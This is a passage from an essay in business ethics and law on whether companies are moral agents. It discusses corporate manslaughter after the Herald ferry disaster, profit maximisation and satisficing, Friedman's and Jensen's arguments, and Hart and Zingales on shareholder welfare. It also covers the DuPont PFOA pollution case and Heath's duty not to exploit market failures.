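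Courts can also choose penalties that harm fewer bystanders. Under the 2007 Act they can order a company to publicise its conviction or to correct the failings that led to the death. By April 2017, according to Northumbria University, they had made publicity orders against only 7 of the 24 companies sentenced, and no remedial orders. These orders would express blame and promote reform more directly than a fine does, so it is odd that courts have relied so heavily on fines, the penalty most open to Hasnas's objection.

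What happened after the *Herald* disaster gives some support to his claim that blame has no practical value. No court convicted the company, but ministers followed up the inquiry with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations, as the transport secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The disaster was also a major reason for an international code on how shipping companies manage safety. These reforms did not require a finding that a company had a guilty mind. However, they followed an official report that publicly condemned the company, and it is hard to know how much would have changed without it. This suggests that a company can be blamed effectively outside a criminal court.

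### A convenient fiction?

Caulfield and Laufer complain that scholars and lawyers invoke corporate moral agency whenever it helps them reach a result they already want, though they do not deny that companies could be moral agents. Werhane, for instance, argued that companies must be morally responsible because otherwise they would be "let off the moral hook", which assumes that they are responsible in the first place. Caulfield and Laufer find the same fault in Pettit's argument about a responsibility gap, and they think criminal law treats corporations as persons only when it is convenient. On their account, American prosecutors usually care more about how a company behaved after an offence than about how culpable it was at the time.

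The charge is only partly fair to Pettit, who argues that companies are fit for blame before he appeals to the gap. The charge applies better to the law. English law now has one offence based on fault in how an organisation is run and another rule that attributes a senior manager's guilt to the company. It would be difficult to derive both from a single theory of corporate agency. A lawyer could reply that legislatures need no theory of corporate minds to give companies useful duties. That is a good defence of a fine for breaking a safety rule, but it is less satisfactory for manslaughter, because the public takes the word to mean that the convicted party was seriously to blame for a death, and this ought to be true.

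Caulfield and Laufer recommend asking what a company is responsible for before anything goes wrong. For a ferry operator, this would mean settling whether the company itself had a duty to make sure its captains knew the doors were shut, and what that duty required. If the company had no duties beyond those of its directors and crew, it had no separate duty to breach.

### Three ways to deal with the ferry company

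On Pettit's view, prosecutors should have been able to convict the company for how it ran its ships, and should also have charged any individual whose own fault was serious enough. Given his developmental reason, the best sentence would have included an order to change how the company handled safety reports, with an inspector to check that it did.

An individualist would have concentrated on the managers. If manslaughter was too hard to prove against them, Parliament could have created a lesser offence for directors who fail to set up a safe system of work, which is close to what Holder wants. Velasquez would still let the company pay the victims.

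Under Hasnas's argument, companies would face civil damages and strict regulation, and only people would face criminal trials. The bereaved families would have received compensation and the ferries would have got their warning lights. But a parent who had lost a daughter on the *Herald* might still feel that the company owed them an admission of guilt, which a payment without blame does not provide. Sheen's report came closer to such an admission than anything the criminal court did.

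## Do firms maximise an objective, and would that rule out moral agency?

A sceptic might accept that groups can form judgements and still think it pointless to be indignant with a ferry company. On this view, a firm simply maximises profit. It fits a warning light if the light costs less than the claims it is likely to prevent, and resenting the firm for that would be like resenting a chess program for taking a knight.

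People who call firms profit-maximisers may mean any of three things:

- Firms choose whichever option they expect to bring the most profit.
- Firms behave roughly as if they chose that way, whatever goes on inside them, because those that behave otherwise go out of business.
- Firms ought to maximise profit, or their market value.

The sceptic needs the first claim or something close to it, because only the first is about how firms decide.

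### Survival without trying

Milton Friedman defended the second claim in 1953. He compared businessmen to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles, though he has not. Friedman thought businessmen do not solve economists' equations either, but that a firm would probably not last long if its conduct was far from the solutions.

Three years earlier, Alchian (1950) had made a more cautious argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. Markets may select firms in the same way. But Alchian thought that a firm needs only positive profits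 to survive, not the highest possible profits. It has to do better than its actual competitors, which it can do without performing well if they perform worse.

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) goes further, using a mathematical model in which a firm's earnings fluctuate at random and the firm fails if its capital runs out. A firm that maximises the expected value of its payments to investors builds up a reserve only to a certain level, beyond which investors gain more from a dividend than from leaving the money in the firm. Because the reserve is limited, a run of losses eventually uses it up. If the chance of such a run were 1% a year, the firm's chance of lasting 500 years would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep adding to its reserve, and it has some chance of never failing. As long as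 some such firms can attract investors, nearly all the firms that survive for a very long time will not have maximised profit.

This result comes from a model, depends on firms being unable to raise new money cheaply when they are in trouble, and concerns the very long run. But it is enough to refute the general claim that only maximisers survive competition.

Even if the second claim were true, it would not help the sceptic much. A traveller might have chosen the road with the petrol stations to visit his mother. Similarly, the dye works might prosper because its founder's religious scruples led it to make safer dyes, which customers turned out to want. The company would then have made the same dyes as a profit-maximiser, but for a different reason.

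### How firms decide

In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) described a puzzle he had come across in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the city's public works department jointly ran the playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, but they kept quarrelling over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's textbooks, they should have shifted money between the two uses until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They could not, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. One official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children could play with adult help.

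Simon later found something similar among business executives. When they read a case study of a company, the sales and accounting executives mostly thought its main problem was sales, while the manufacturing executives thought it was internal organisation.

Simon concluded that people in organisations often look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Suppose a dye works needs a boiler. Its buyer decides to spend no more than £80,000 and to insist on delivery by March, looks at boilers one at a time, and takes the first that meets both standards. If good offers are plentiful she raises her standards, and if they are scarce she lowers them. An economist could redescribe this as maximisation by adding the cost of searching, so that she stops when another day of looking would cost more than it would save. Simon had worked out such a case himself, but he replied that the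 buyer would then have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search, in a situation already too complicated for her to find the best option.

Richard Cyert and James March, who had studied company decisions alongside Simon, described the firm in a 1963 book as a coalition. At the dye works, the sales staff want full warehouses, the finance department wants little money tied up in stock, the production staff want long, steady runs, and the shareholders want dividends. The firm's goals are the terms these groups reach by bargaining, and those terms need not be consistent. In Simon's own theory, an organisation survives if its employees, investors, customers and suppliers all get enough from it to stay. They can bargain for any money left over, and the theory doesn't imply that the owners will get it all.

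Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, give another reason to doubt that firms maximise profit. They complain that economists treat the firm as a profit-maximising "black box" without explaining how people with conflicting aims bring this about. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full price of a £10,000 office carpet. If he sells 90% of the shares, it costs him only £1,000 and the other shareholders pay the rest, so he is likely to buy more carpets. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, which Edmans (2021), in *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling*, describes as the welfare lost when managers do not act in shareholders' interests. Audits and bonuses can reduce these losses but also cost money.

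DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, estimated how much profit some large firms give up. A chain that wants as much profit as possible should usually charge less in places where customers are quick to stop buying. In the simplest model, the most profitable price is

p = c × e / (e − 1)

Here c is the cost of supplying one more unit, and e is the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If a box of cereal costs $1 to supply, the most profitable price is $2 in a town where e is 2 and $1.50 in a town where e is 3. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that elasticities vary a good deal between the shops of a single chain, yet most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their shops. The two economists estimate that the median chain loses $16 million of profit a year compared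 with optimal pricing. According to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), an earlier draft put the loss at 7 to 9% of profits.

Uniform prices may be more profitable than these estimates suggest. Customers may resent paying more than people in the next town, and a single national price may discourage local price wars. DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss several explanations for uniform pricing, including managerial inertia. They also found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximisation would predict. So the chains respond to profit but probably do not maximise it.

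Executives' statements about their own aims do not settle whether firms maximise an objective. *Bringing Corporate Governance Down to Earth* (Rogge, 2020) cites a 2017 article claiming that most chief executives and boards believe their main duty is to maximise shareholder value. Two years later Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, introduced a statement in which 181 chief executives promised to deliver value to employees, communities and others as well as shareholders. Dimon said that this "more accurately reflects" how their companies operate. Executives have reasons to tell investors that they put shareholders first and to tell the public that they serve other groups too.

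### Jensen's single objective

The third claim, that firms ought to maximise, has a well-known defence by one of the economists who had complained about the black box. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that a firm should maximise its total market value, which includes the value of its debt as well as its shares. His target is stakeholder theory, which tells managers to consider everyone with an interest in the firm. Part of his argument is purely logical:

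1. It is impossible to maximise in more than one dimension at once.
2. Purposeful behaviour therefore requires an objective that gives each option a single value.
3. Stakeholder theory does not specify how to trade one group's interests off against another's, so it provides no such objective.
4. Managers who follow stakeholder theory therefore cannot act purposefully.

Suppose the dye works has three plans for its machinery. It could score each plan x with the formula

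V(x) = π(x) − w × n(x)

where π(x) is the yearly profit, n(x) is the expected number of serious injuries a year, and w is how much profit the company would give up to prevent one injury. The last three columns of the table give the score of each plan, in millions of pounds, for different values of w.

| Plan | Profit | Injuries | w = 0 | w = £200,000 | w = £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old machines | £5.0m | 4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | −3.0 |
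| Fit guards | £4.6m | 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Rebuild the works | £3.0m | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

As Jensen says, the company cannot have both the highest profit and the fewest injuries, but it can maximise V, which combines the two. Licht mistakenly writes in *The Maximands of Corporate Governance* that calculus forbids maximising an expression with more than one unknown. Calculus allows that, though one choice generally cannot maximise two different quantities. A company that cares only about profit sets w at zero and keeps the old machines. If w is between about £133,000 and £1.6 million, the company fits the guards, and if w is higher, it rebuilds. Each of these objectives gives every plan a single value. The logical argument therefore requires a definite trade-off between profit and safety, but it does not imply that safety should count for nothing.

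Jensen needs a separate claim about welfare to argue that a firm's single objective should be market value. He holds that society is best off when every firm maximises its value, provided that there are no externalities or monopolies and everything has a price. He thinks a firm that neglects its employees and customers cannot maximise its value, so he does not want managers to ignore injuries. But on his proposal, w would be whatever an injury costs the firm in the long run.

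The second premise is also too strong. The boiler buyer acts purposefully without giving any boiler a score. A board could also decide to always choose the plan with the fewest injuries and consider profit only when two plans tie. That rule is definite, but if injuries and profits can both vary continuously, no way of giving each plan a single number will reproduce the rule's ranking.

Jensen's better argument is about accountability. If a firm has two dozen goals and no agreed trade-offs, almost any decision will serve one of them. A manager can say that she closed a workshop for the investors or kept a loss-making one open for the staff. Jensen complains that such a system is a scorecard "which gives no score", and he suspects that managers like it because it leaves them unaccountable.

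A company could answer much of this complaint by publishing its value of w. If the figure were £200,000, anyone with access to the safety records could check whether the manager should have fitted the guards. Someone would still have to choose the figure, and managers might press for one that justified what they already wanted to do. Market value is harder to adjust. But Jensen wants managers to maximise long-run value, which also leaves them room for excuses, because a manager who has made a disastrous acquisition can say that it will pay off in ten years.

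Rogge objects that managers cannot maximise a single score except in rare circumstances, such as when a board is selling the company and has only to get the best price. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, he rejects maximisation as a general rule. His objection works against a literal duty to find the best option, but not against a duty to aim at higher value, just as a chess player can try to win without being able to calculate the best move. Jensen's proposal includes this second kind of duty, since he restated it in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002) as "long-term value maximization or value seeking".

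### Can a maximiser be a moral agent?

The sceptic's argument about the ferry company has two premises:

1. A firm does nothing except maximise profit.
2. Something that does nothing except maximise an objective cannot recognise moral reasons and act on them.
3. A firm is therefore not a moral agent.

The evidence about pricing and satisficing counts against the first premise as it stands, but the sceptic can easily repair it. Losing $16 million a year through inertia does not make a supermarket chain any more moral. The sceptic needs only the weaker premise that firms judge their options solely by profit, whether they look for the best option or one that is good enough. This is probably true of some firms, but it is false of any firm that would fit the guards even if injuries cost it nothing.

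Jensen and Meckling's theory does not support the sceptic's argument either. According to Gindis's *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, they define the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts between individuals. *Against Corporate Contractualism*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that such a firm therefore has no objective function of its own. On that view, a firm is not an agent at all, so it can be neither a moral agent nor a ruthless maximiser.

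Maximising an objective does not rule out moral agency. Utilitarians believe that one should always do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. A person who managed to live by this principle would maximise an objective with every choice, and she would still be a moral agent.

The content of an objective does not settle whether whoever pursues it is a moral agent, so the sceptic cannot separate the utilitarian from the firm just by saying that her objective is moral and profit is not. A miser who cares only about money is a moral agent, and people blame him because he could see that his sister needs help and does not give it. A computer that added up everyone's well-being and carried out whichever plan had the highest total would not be a moral agent merely because its formula came from moral philosophy. The utilitarian differs from the computer because she adopted her principle for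 reasons, and could give it up if someone convinced her that it required framing an innocent man and that this was wrong.

An organisation's ability to revise its objective therefore matters more than whether it maximises one. Its reason for the revision also matters. If the dye works raises w from £200,000 to £2 million because its insurer has raised the premium for injuries, it has only recalculated what injuries cost, and its real objective is still profit. But suppose an injured worker tells the board what his life is now like, and the directors conclude that the company has been giving injuries too little weight and raise w, although nothing else has changed. The company has then changed its objective for a moral reason, provided that the decision belongs to the company and not just to its directors.

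Competition may leave a firm little room to do this. If every rival dumps its waste, a dye works that pays for treatment may go bankrupt. Pettit's condition of value sensitivity requires enough control to act on one's judgements. But a company with no affordable alternative is like a person acting under a threat, who has an excuse and is still a moral agent. The evidence that firms do not maximise also suggests that competition leaves some of them room to act. If a retail chain can give up $16 million a year through inertia and stay in business, it could probably give up a similar amount to avoid doing something wrong.

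### A limit or a price

A moral agent must also be able to refuse an option because it is wrong. Suppose treating its waste would cost the dye works £300,000 a year. The fine for dumping is £1 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that inspectors will notice. If the company sees the fine as just another cost, it dumps the waste, because the expected fine is £200,000. If the government doubles inspections and the chance rises to two in five, the expected fine is £400,000 and the company builds a treatment plant. A company that sees the law as a limit on what it may do rules out dumping before comparing costs, so it treats the waste in both cases.

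The two companies behave identically whenever the expected fine is high enough. Outsiders can tell them apart only by what they do when breaking the law would be profitable.

Treating a fine as a price is sometimes acceptable. Some penalties work much like fees, and a courier who pays the occasional parking ticket does little harm. But a company is wrong to treat a fine this way when the law forbids something to protect people, because paying the fine does not give the company permission to harm them.

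An economist could still describe the second company as a maximiser by giving every illegal option a score of minus infinity. A company that refuses to do wrong can therefore also be a maximiser, which is a further reason to reject the sceptic's second premise. But a fixed limit is not enough for moral agency. A chess program never moves a rook diagonally, but it has no view about whether doing so would be wrong. John Ladd accepted that organisations could have such limits but still denied that they were moral agents.

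Suppose, however, that the dye works starts using a new fixing agent that no law restricts. One of its engineers finds that it damages the lungs of workers at the factories that buy the cloth. The workers are abroad and unlikely ever to discover the cause. The board withdraws the product, loses the sales, and adds a rule that the company must test new chemicals for harm to its customers' staff. The company has recognised a wrong that was not on its list and changed the list because of it, which a system that only applied fixed limits could not have done.

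### Bakan's psychopath

In *The Corporation* (2004), the legal scholar Joel Bakan compares the corporation to a psychopath. He argues that the law requires a corporation to put its own interests and those of its shareholders first, so it can care about others only as a means to that end. The psychologist Robert Hare, who designed a widely used checklist for psychopathy, helped him match corporate behaviour to items on the checklist, such as lack of remorse and disregard for others.

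The comparison fits a company that treats every fine as a price. Such a company may know exactly which of its acts people consider wrong, but use that knowledge only to predict lawsuits and bad publicity. The comparison does not fit the company that withdrew the fixing agent. Bakan could reply that directors who gave up profit like this would be breaching their legal duty, but lawyers disagree about that duty. Rogge quotes a 2009 textbook in which Stephen Bainbridge calls it "well-settled" that directors must maximise shareholder wealth, and also cites writers who think this is wrong. Even if Bainbridge is right about the duty, it does not follow that companies obey it.

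The comparison also doesn't settle whether a company is to blame, because philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are morally responsible. Calling a company a psychopath could therefore either condemn it or excuse it. But a psychopath did not choose his condition and cannot easily change it, whereas a board can usually change the arrangements that may make its company indifferent, such as a bonus scheme that rewards only output or a rule that sends every complaint straight to the lawyers. If the directors have heard what these arrangements do to people and keep them anyway, the company seems more like a person who is able to listen but chooses not to.

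## When does the pursuit of profit serve the public?

A company may be useful to the people around it even if it listens to nobody. It earns a profit only if it makes things that people will pay for, and competitors can take its customers if it wastes materials or charges too much. This is the usual economic case for profit, but Milton Friedman's 1970 essay relies more on a political argument about who is entitled to decide how a company spends its money.

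### Friedman's argument

In outline, Friedman argues as follows:

1. An executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the rules of society.
2. If he spends more on a social aim than is good for the company, he is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if returns fall, from customers if prices rise and from employees if wages fall.
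3. Taking people's money for public purposes and deciding how to spend it amounts to taxation, which is a job for government.
4. Nobody elected the executive to do this job, and knowing how to run a company does not make him an expert on inflation or poverty.
5. Executives should therefore pursue profit within the rules, and leave social aims to governments and to individuals who spend their own money.

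Under this argument, owners can still be generous. A sole proprietor may give up profit for a good cause, and the founders of a hospital can tell its manager to provide care instead of making money.

Whether the pursuit of profit serves the public depends heavily on the rules businesses must follow. At the end of the essay, Friedman describes these rules as open and free competition "without deception or fraud". Earlier he says that executives must conform to ethical custom as well as the law. If ethical custom forbids poisoning a neighbour's well, an executive must not do it even where it is legal and profitable. Friedman would then disagree with his critics less than people suppose. But he also says that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is spending other people's money, so he probably did not mean ethical custom to demand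 much.

The second step covers only the money of people who deal with the company. A factory that pollutes a river also takes something from the people downstream, who never agreed to it. If spending shareholders' money without their consent resembles a tax, so does this pollution. Friedman's ideal is a market in which nobody coerces anybody and everyone who takes part benefits, but the people downstream cannot choose whether to take part.

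### The conditions for an efficient market

The economic argument for profit rests on the first theorem of welfare economics. Under certain conditions, a market in which firms maximise profit and consumers buy what they most want reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) explain why owners would want their firm to maximise its value in such a market. Suppose a firm too small to affect any price finds a way to raise its profit. Its owners have more to spend and everyone else faces the same prices, so nobody loses. The firm's value to its shareholders then equals its contribution to society.

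Three of the conditions matter most here:

- Competition: no buyer or seller can influence prices. Suppose the only ferry to an island has three possible passengers, who would pay £10, £5 and £3, and carrying each of them costs £2. If the owner has to charge everybody the same fare, she earns most by charging £10. Two people stay behind, although both would have paid more than their crossing cost.
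- Full information: buyers and sellers know what they are exchanging. A dealer who hides a crack in a boiler can profit from a sale that leaves the buyer worse off.
- No externalities, whether harmful like the dye works' waste or beneficial like the beekeeper's bees.

Even when the conditions hold, an efficient outcome may be very unequal. If one family owns nearly everything, the outcome may already be efficient, because taking anything from that family would make it worse off. The theorem shows that when a market meets the conditions, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, which is less than most people mean by the public interest.

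### A paper mill and a river

Suppose a paper mill can bleach its pulp in two ways. Each year, the cheaper process saves the mill £2 million, but its waste does £6 million of harm to people downstream. Preventing the harm would cost only the £2 million saved, while repairing the damage afterwards would cost £5 million a year.

| Process | Yearly profit | Yearly harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
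| Clean | £10m | £0 | £10m |
| Cheap | £12m | £6m | £6m |

A mill that maximises profit chooses the cheap process, which leaves society £4 million a year worse off.

A tax equal to the harm would stop the pollution, because polluting would save the mill £2 million but add £6 million in tax. Any tax above £2 million would stop this mill, but a tax equal to the harm also gives the right result for mills with different costs. A £3 million tax would not stop a second mill that had to spend £4 million to prevent the same harm, though prevention would be worthwhile. If prevention cost a third mill £8 million, it would pollute and pay the £6 million tax. That is efficient, because prevention would cost more than the harm, but the people downstream still lose unless they are compensated. To set the tax, the government has to know how much harm the waste does, which may be difficult, but it does not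 need to know each mill's costs.

Governments often ban a harmful act instead and fine anyone inspectors catch. If the mill treats the fine as a price and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching it, the fine must exceed £10 million to outweigh the £2 million it saves by polluting. A fine equal to the harm would cost it only £1.2 million on average, so it would still pollute.

A fine can be too large to collect, since a mill with assets of £8 million cannot pay £10 million. Larger fines also give the mill more to gain from hiding the offence. Suppose the fine is £12 million and the chance of detection is one in five, so that polluting costs the mill £2.4 million on average. If the mill could halve that chance by spending £200,000 a year on concealment, polluting would cost it only £1.4 million, including the concealment, and it would pollute after all.

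### What owners cannot undo with their dividends

Friedman could answer that owners who care about the river should take the extra £2 million in dividends and spend it on the river. That works for charity, since a pound does the same good whether a company or a shareholder gives it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that it does not work when a company's profit and the damage it does are inseparable.

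At the mill, £2 million would have prevented all the harm. Once the harm is done, the same money pays for only two-fifths of the repairs, so £3.6 million of harm remains even if every owner gives up the whole extra dividend. Each owner also has a reason to let the others pay, whereas if the mill keeps the clean process, every owner automatically bears a share of the cost.

Owners who care about the river may therefore prefer the clean process even though it makes their shares less valuable. Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's premise that managers should serve the owners, but conclude that managers should maximise the owners' welfare and not the company's market value. Their model makes the following assumptions:

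- The company chooses between a clean and a dirty action. The harm can be measured in money and falls on people other than the owners.
- An owner gives the harm a weight λ between 0 and 1, but only if she feels responsible for the decision.
- She counts only a fraction of the harm, equal to the fraction of the company that she owns.
- After the decision, the harm makes no difference to how well off she is. She will pay full price for shares in a polluting company if somebody else chose to pollute.

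In millions of pounds, someone who owns a fraction α of the mill and feels responsible for the decision prefers the clean process if

α × 10 > α × (12 − 6λ)

which is true whenever λ is more than one-third. In other words, she must care about a pound of harm to strangers more than she cares about 33p of her own.

The third assumption is partly a convenience. Without it, a shareholder with one ten-thousandth of the shares would weigh the full £6 million of harm against £200 of her own money, and almost any concern for others would outweigh the money. Real shareholders may feel more responsible than those in the model, or hardly responsible at all.

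Hart and Zingales use the model to explain why companies may come to ignore harm even when most of their owners care about it. Suppose the mill is worth one year's profit. A bidder who cares only about money offers £11 million for the clean mill, which is worth £10 million, and plans to switch to the cheap process and make it worth £12 million. If he can also force anyone who holds out to accept a lower price later, each small shareholder will sell. Her own decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it. Nobody makes the opposite bid, because a buyer who cared about the river would pay £12 million for a polluting mill that would be worth only £10 million once clean. Hart and Zingales add that this effect is probably weaker than it once was, since American courts and companies' own defences now make such bids difficult.

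Friedman might object that a clean process taxes owners who wanted the money. Hart and Zingales reply that no decision is neutral, because polluting harms owners who wanted a clean river. They also think that owners increasingly care about such harm, and report that 81% of DuPont's shareholders voted in 2021 to make the company disclose how much plastic it releases. But publishing a figure costs a company little, so this vote is weak evidence that the shareholders would give up much profit.

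A more serious limitation is that the owners are not the public. If most of the mill's owners have a λ below one-third, a manager who follows their wishes will still pollute. The owners' concern for others can reduce the need for taxes and laws, but the people downstream would be unwise to depend on it.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

Many experts think that regulation, lawsuits and fear of a bad reputation together prevent most serious harm from the pursuit of profit. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% denied that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities and 30% agreed that it does. Shapira and Zingales (2026) cite the survey in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, then use thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to describe a case in which all three safeguards failed for decades.

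The chemical company DuPont used a substance called PFOA to make Teflon from 1951 to 2013. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA did not break down in nature and built up in the human body. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported a study in which rat fetuses exposed to PFOA developed defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven of its workers, and two had similar defects. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not warn the authorities or the neighbours.

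In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it with equipment to reduce emissions, or keep using it without. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but chose to continue without the equipment, and the company later more than doubled production.

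According to the memo of the meeting, replacing PFOA would put an estimated $100–200 million of annual profit at risk. An incinerator to reduce the emissions would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales used these figures and later events to estimate what each option was worth in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
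| Cost of reducing emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to people's health | At least $369 million |
| Later fines, damages and settlements | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest the plant and excludes environmental damage. Even so, it is nearly twenty times the cost of reducing the emissions, so not installing the incinerator was clearly bad for society.

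DuPont's pollution could still have been good for its shareholders. Its known penalties came to more than $1.1 billion, but it paid most of them decades later, and money due in thirty years is worth much less than money due today. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984. If all the penalties were worth $100 million in 1984, spending $18.8 million to avoid them made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay was more than about 19%.

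Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19%, because several unlikely events led to the penalties. Through a family connection, the farmers who first sued found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. Emails from DuPont's lawyer became evidence, and a West Virginia court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay for a study of about 65,000 people, which led to proof of a link with disease. If each of these four events had an independent one-in-two chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

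This calculation probably understates the risk of exposure, because it covers only one chain of events and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. The 19% threshold may also be slightly too high, because the $18.8 million used to calculate it matches the cost of running the incinerator for ever. If DuPont had expected to run it only until 2013, the cost would have been about $15 million and the threshold about 15%.

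Better evidence comes from an amnesty in 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been getting away with hiding a great deal, so the executives had some reason to think the risk of being caught was small.

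Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting may well have maximised shareholder value. This does not mean that the executives calculated this and knowingly accepted the harm. The memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. But the company had a reason not to find out more. When its scientists asked for money to study PFOA further in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

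DuPont kept information from people who were drinking the chemical, and in 2005 it paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claim that it had failed to report what it knew. That looks like deception, which Friedman's rules forbid, so he need not approve of it. The case is evidence against the view that a company can expect to stay within those rules just by following its long-term financial interests.

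### Correcting firms from outside

The DuPont case shows how each kind of outside pressure can fail. The delay weakened the threat of lawsuits, and the threat to individual reputations even more. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 board members from 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not connect the others with PFOA.

Regulation failed partly because the law relied on companies to report on themselves. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using chemicals already on the market. The EPA could not require tests of such a chemical unless it had evidence of a substantial risk, and usually only the manufacturer could supply that evidence. A company with a profitable chemical therefore did better if it never looked for the risk. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the EPA now has to assess old chemicals as well as new ones.

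Shapira and Zingales doubt that raising penalties alone would help, because it would make secrecy more valuable. They would rather pay people to reveal secrets. American law already allows someone who exposes fraud against the government to sue on its behalf and keep 15% of what the fraudster pays. If a similar rule had covered pollution, 15% of the 2017 settlement would have come to about $100 million. One DuPont employee later said he had kept quiet because he would not go against "the paycheck that supported my family". Courts could also charge interest from the date of the harm, so that companies gain nothing by delaying.

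All these remedies depend on lawmakers, and firms try to influence the laws that bind them. Suppose the government proposes the £6 million tax on the mill. The tax would make the mill switch to the clean process, so it would pay up to £2 million a year to defeat the tax. If 60,000 people live downstream, they would gain £6 million in total but only £100 each, whether or not they campaigned. A tax that would make society better off may therefore fail because its opponents are few and organised.

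Shapira and Zingales say that DuPont and other large chemical companies lobbied hard over the 1976 Act and helped to shape it. The work they cite discusses how established firms in general win exemptions, so it does not show how much DuPont itself shaped the Act. Their evidence about the people who enforced the rules is more specific. A West Virginia official signed an agreement with DuPont over PFOA and then joined the consulting firm that DuPont had hired to carry it out. DuPont also hired two former senior EPA officials to handle its dealings with regulators. Such moves are not always harmful, since some studies suggest that officials enforce the law more vigorously to impress future employers. But an official has a reason to avoid offending the largest polluter in the area if it is also the main employer of chemists.

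Lobbying is a serious problem for Friedman's argument. He wants companies to make money and governments to decide on social aims, but companies may be able to make money by changing what the government decides. He says it would be inconsistent of him to ask executives to give up profitable "window dressing", because that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. By the same reasoning, he could not consistently ask them to give up profitable lobbying. Unless his rules forbid such lobbying, executives who do as he says will weaken the rules that are supposed to make their pursuit of profit acceptable.

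### Heath's duty not to exploit market failures

Taxes and fines can change what a firm does even if it responds only to profit, but the duty proposed by the philosopher Joseph Heath requires someone in the firm to refuse a profitable option because it is wrong. According to a review of his 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath derives this duty from the conditions for an efficient market, not from ideas about rights or fairness.

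Society has a good reason to let firms compete for profit if competition leads to efficient outcomes. That reason does not cover profits a firm makes only because the market has failed. Managers therefore have a duty, in the words of *Justice Failure* (2018), "to avoid profiting off of market failure". At the paper mill, they would have to keep the clean process even if no law required it, because the cheap one is profitable only while nobody charges the mill for damaging the river. They could still close a workshop that loses money, or take customers from a rival by making better paper. Michael Jensen's case for maximising market value also depends on the conditions for an efficient market, but Heath turns those conditions into duties.

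This gives Heath an answer to the first step of Friedman's argument. If it would be wrong for the owners to poison the river themselves, they cannot make it right by employing a manager to do it. His later book, *Ethics for Capitalists*, extends the duty beyond managers to anyone who takes part in a market, as Mejia and Mass explain in a review.

One objection is that firms that comply lose out to competitors that don't. Suppose rival mills all use the cheap process, and the price of paper falls until our mill would earn only £500,000 a year with that process and lose £1.5 million with the clean one. If the managers refuse to pollute, the mill closes. Its employees lose their jobs, its customers buy from the polluters, and other rivers may get dirtier.

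Hart and Zingales point out that competition can also make it cheaper for the owners to refuse to pollute. They now give up only £500,000 by refusing, because they can close the mill and avoid the loss. A λ of one-twelfth is therefore enough to make them refuse, down from one-third. But this does not help the employees or make the refusal any more useful if a rival takes over the mill's trade.

*What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that, in a real market, the duty Heath assigns to firms is too demanding if they must do whatever efficiency requires, and not demanding enough if he gives up the goal of efficiency. The article also argues that restraint by managers alone would not make markets efficient if everyone else continued to exploit market failures. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, likewise denies that Heath's approach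 applies outside ideal conditions.

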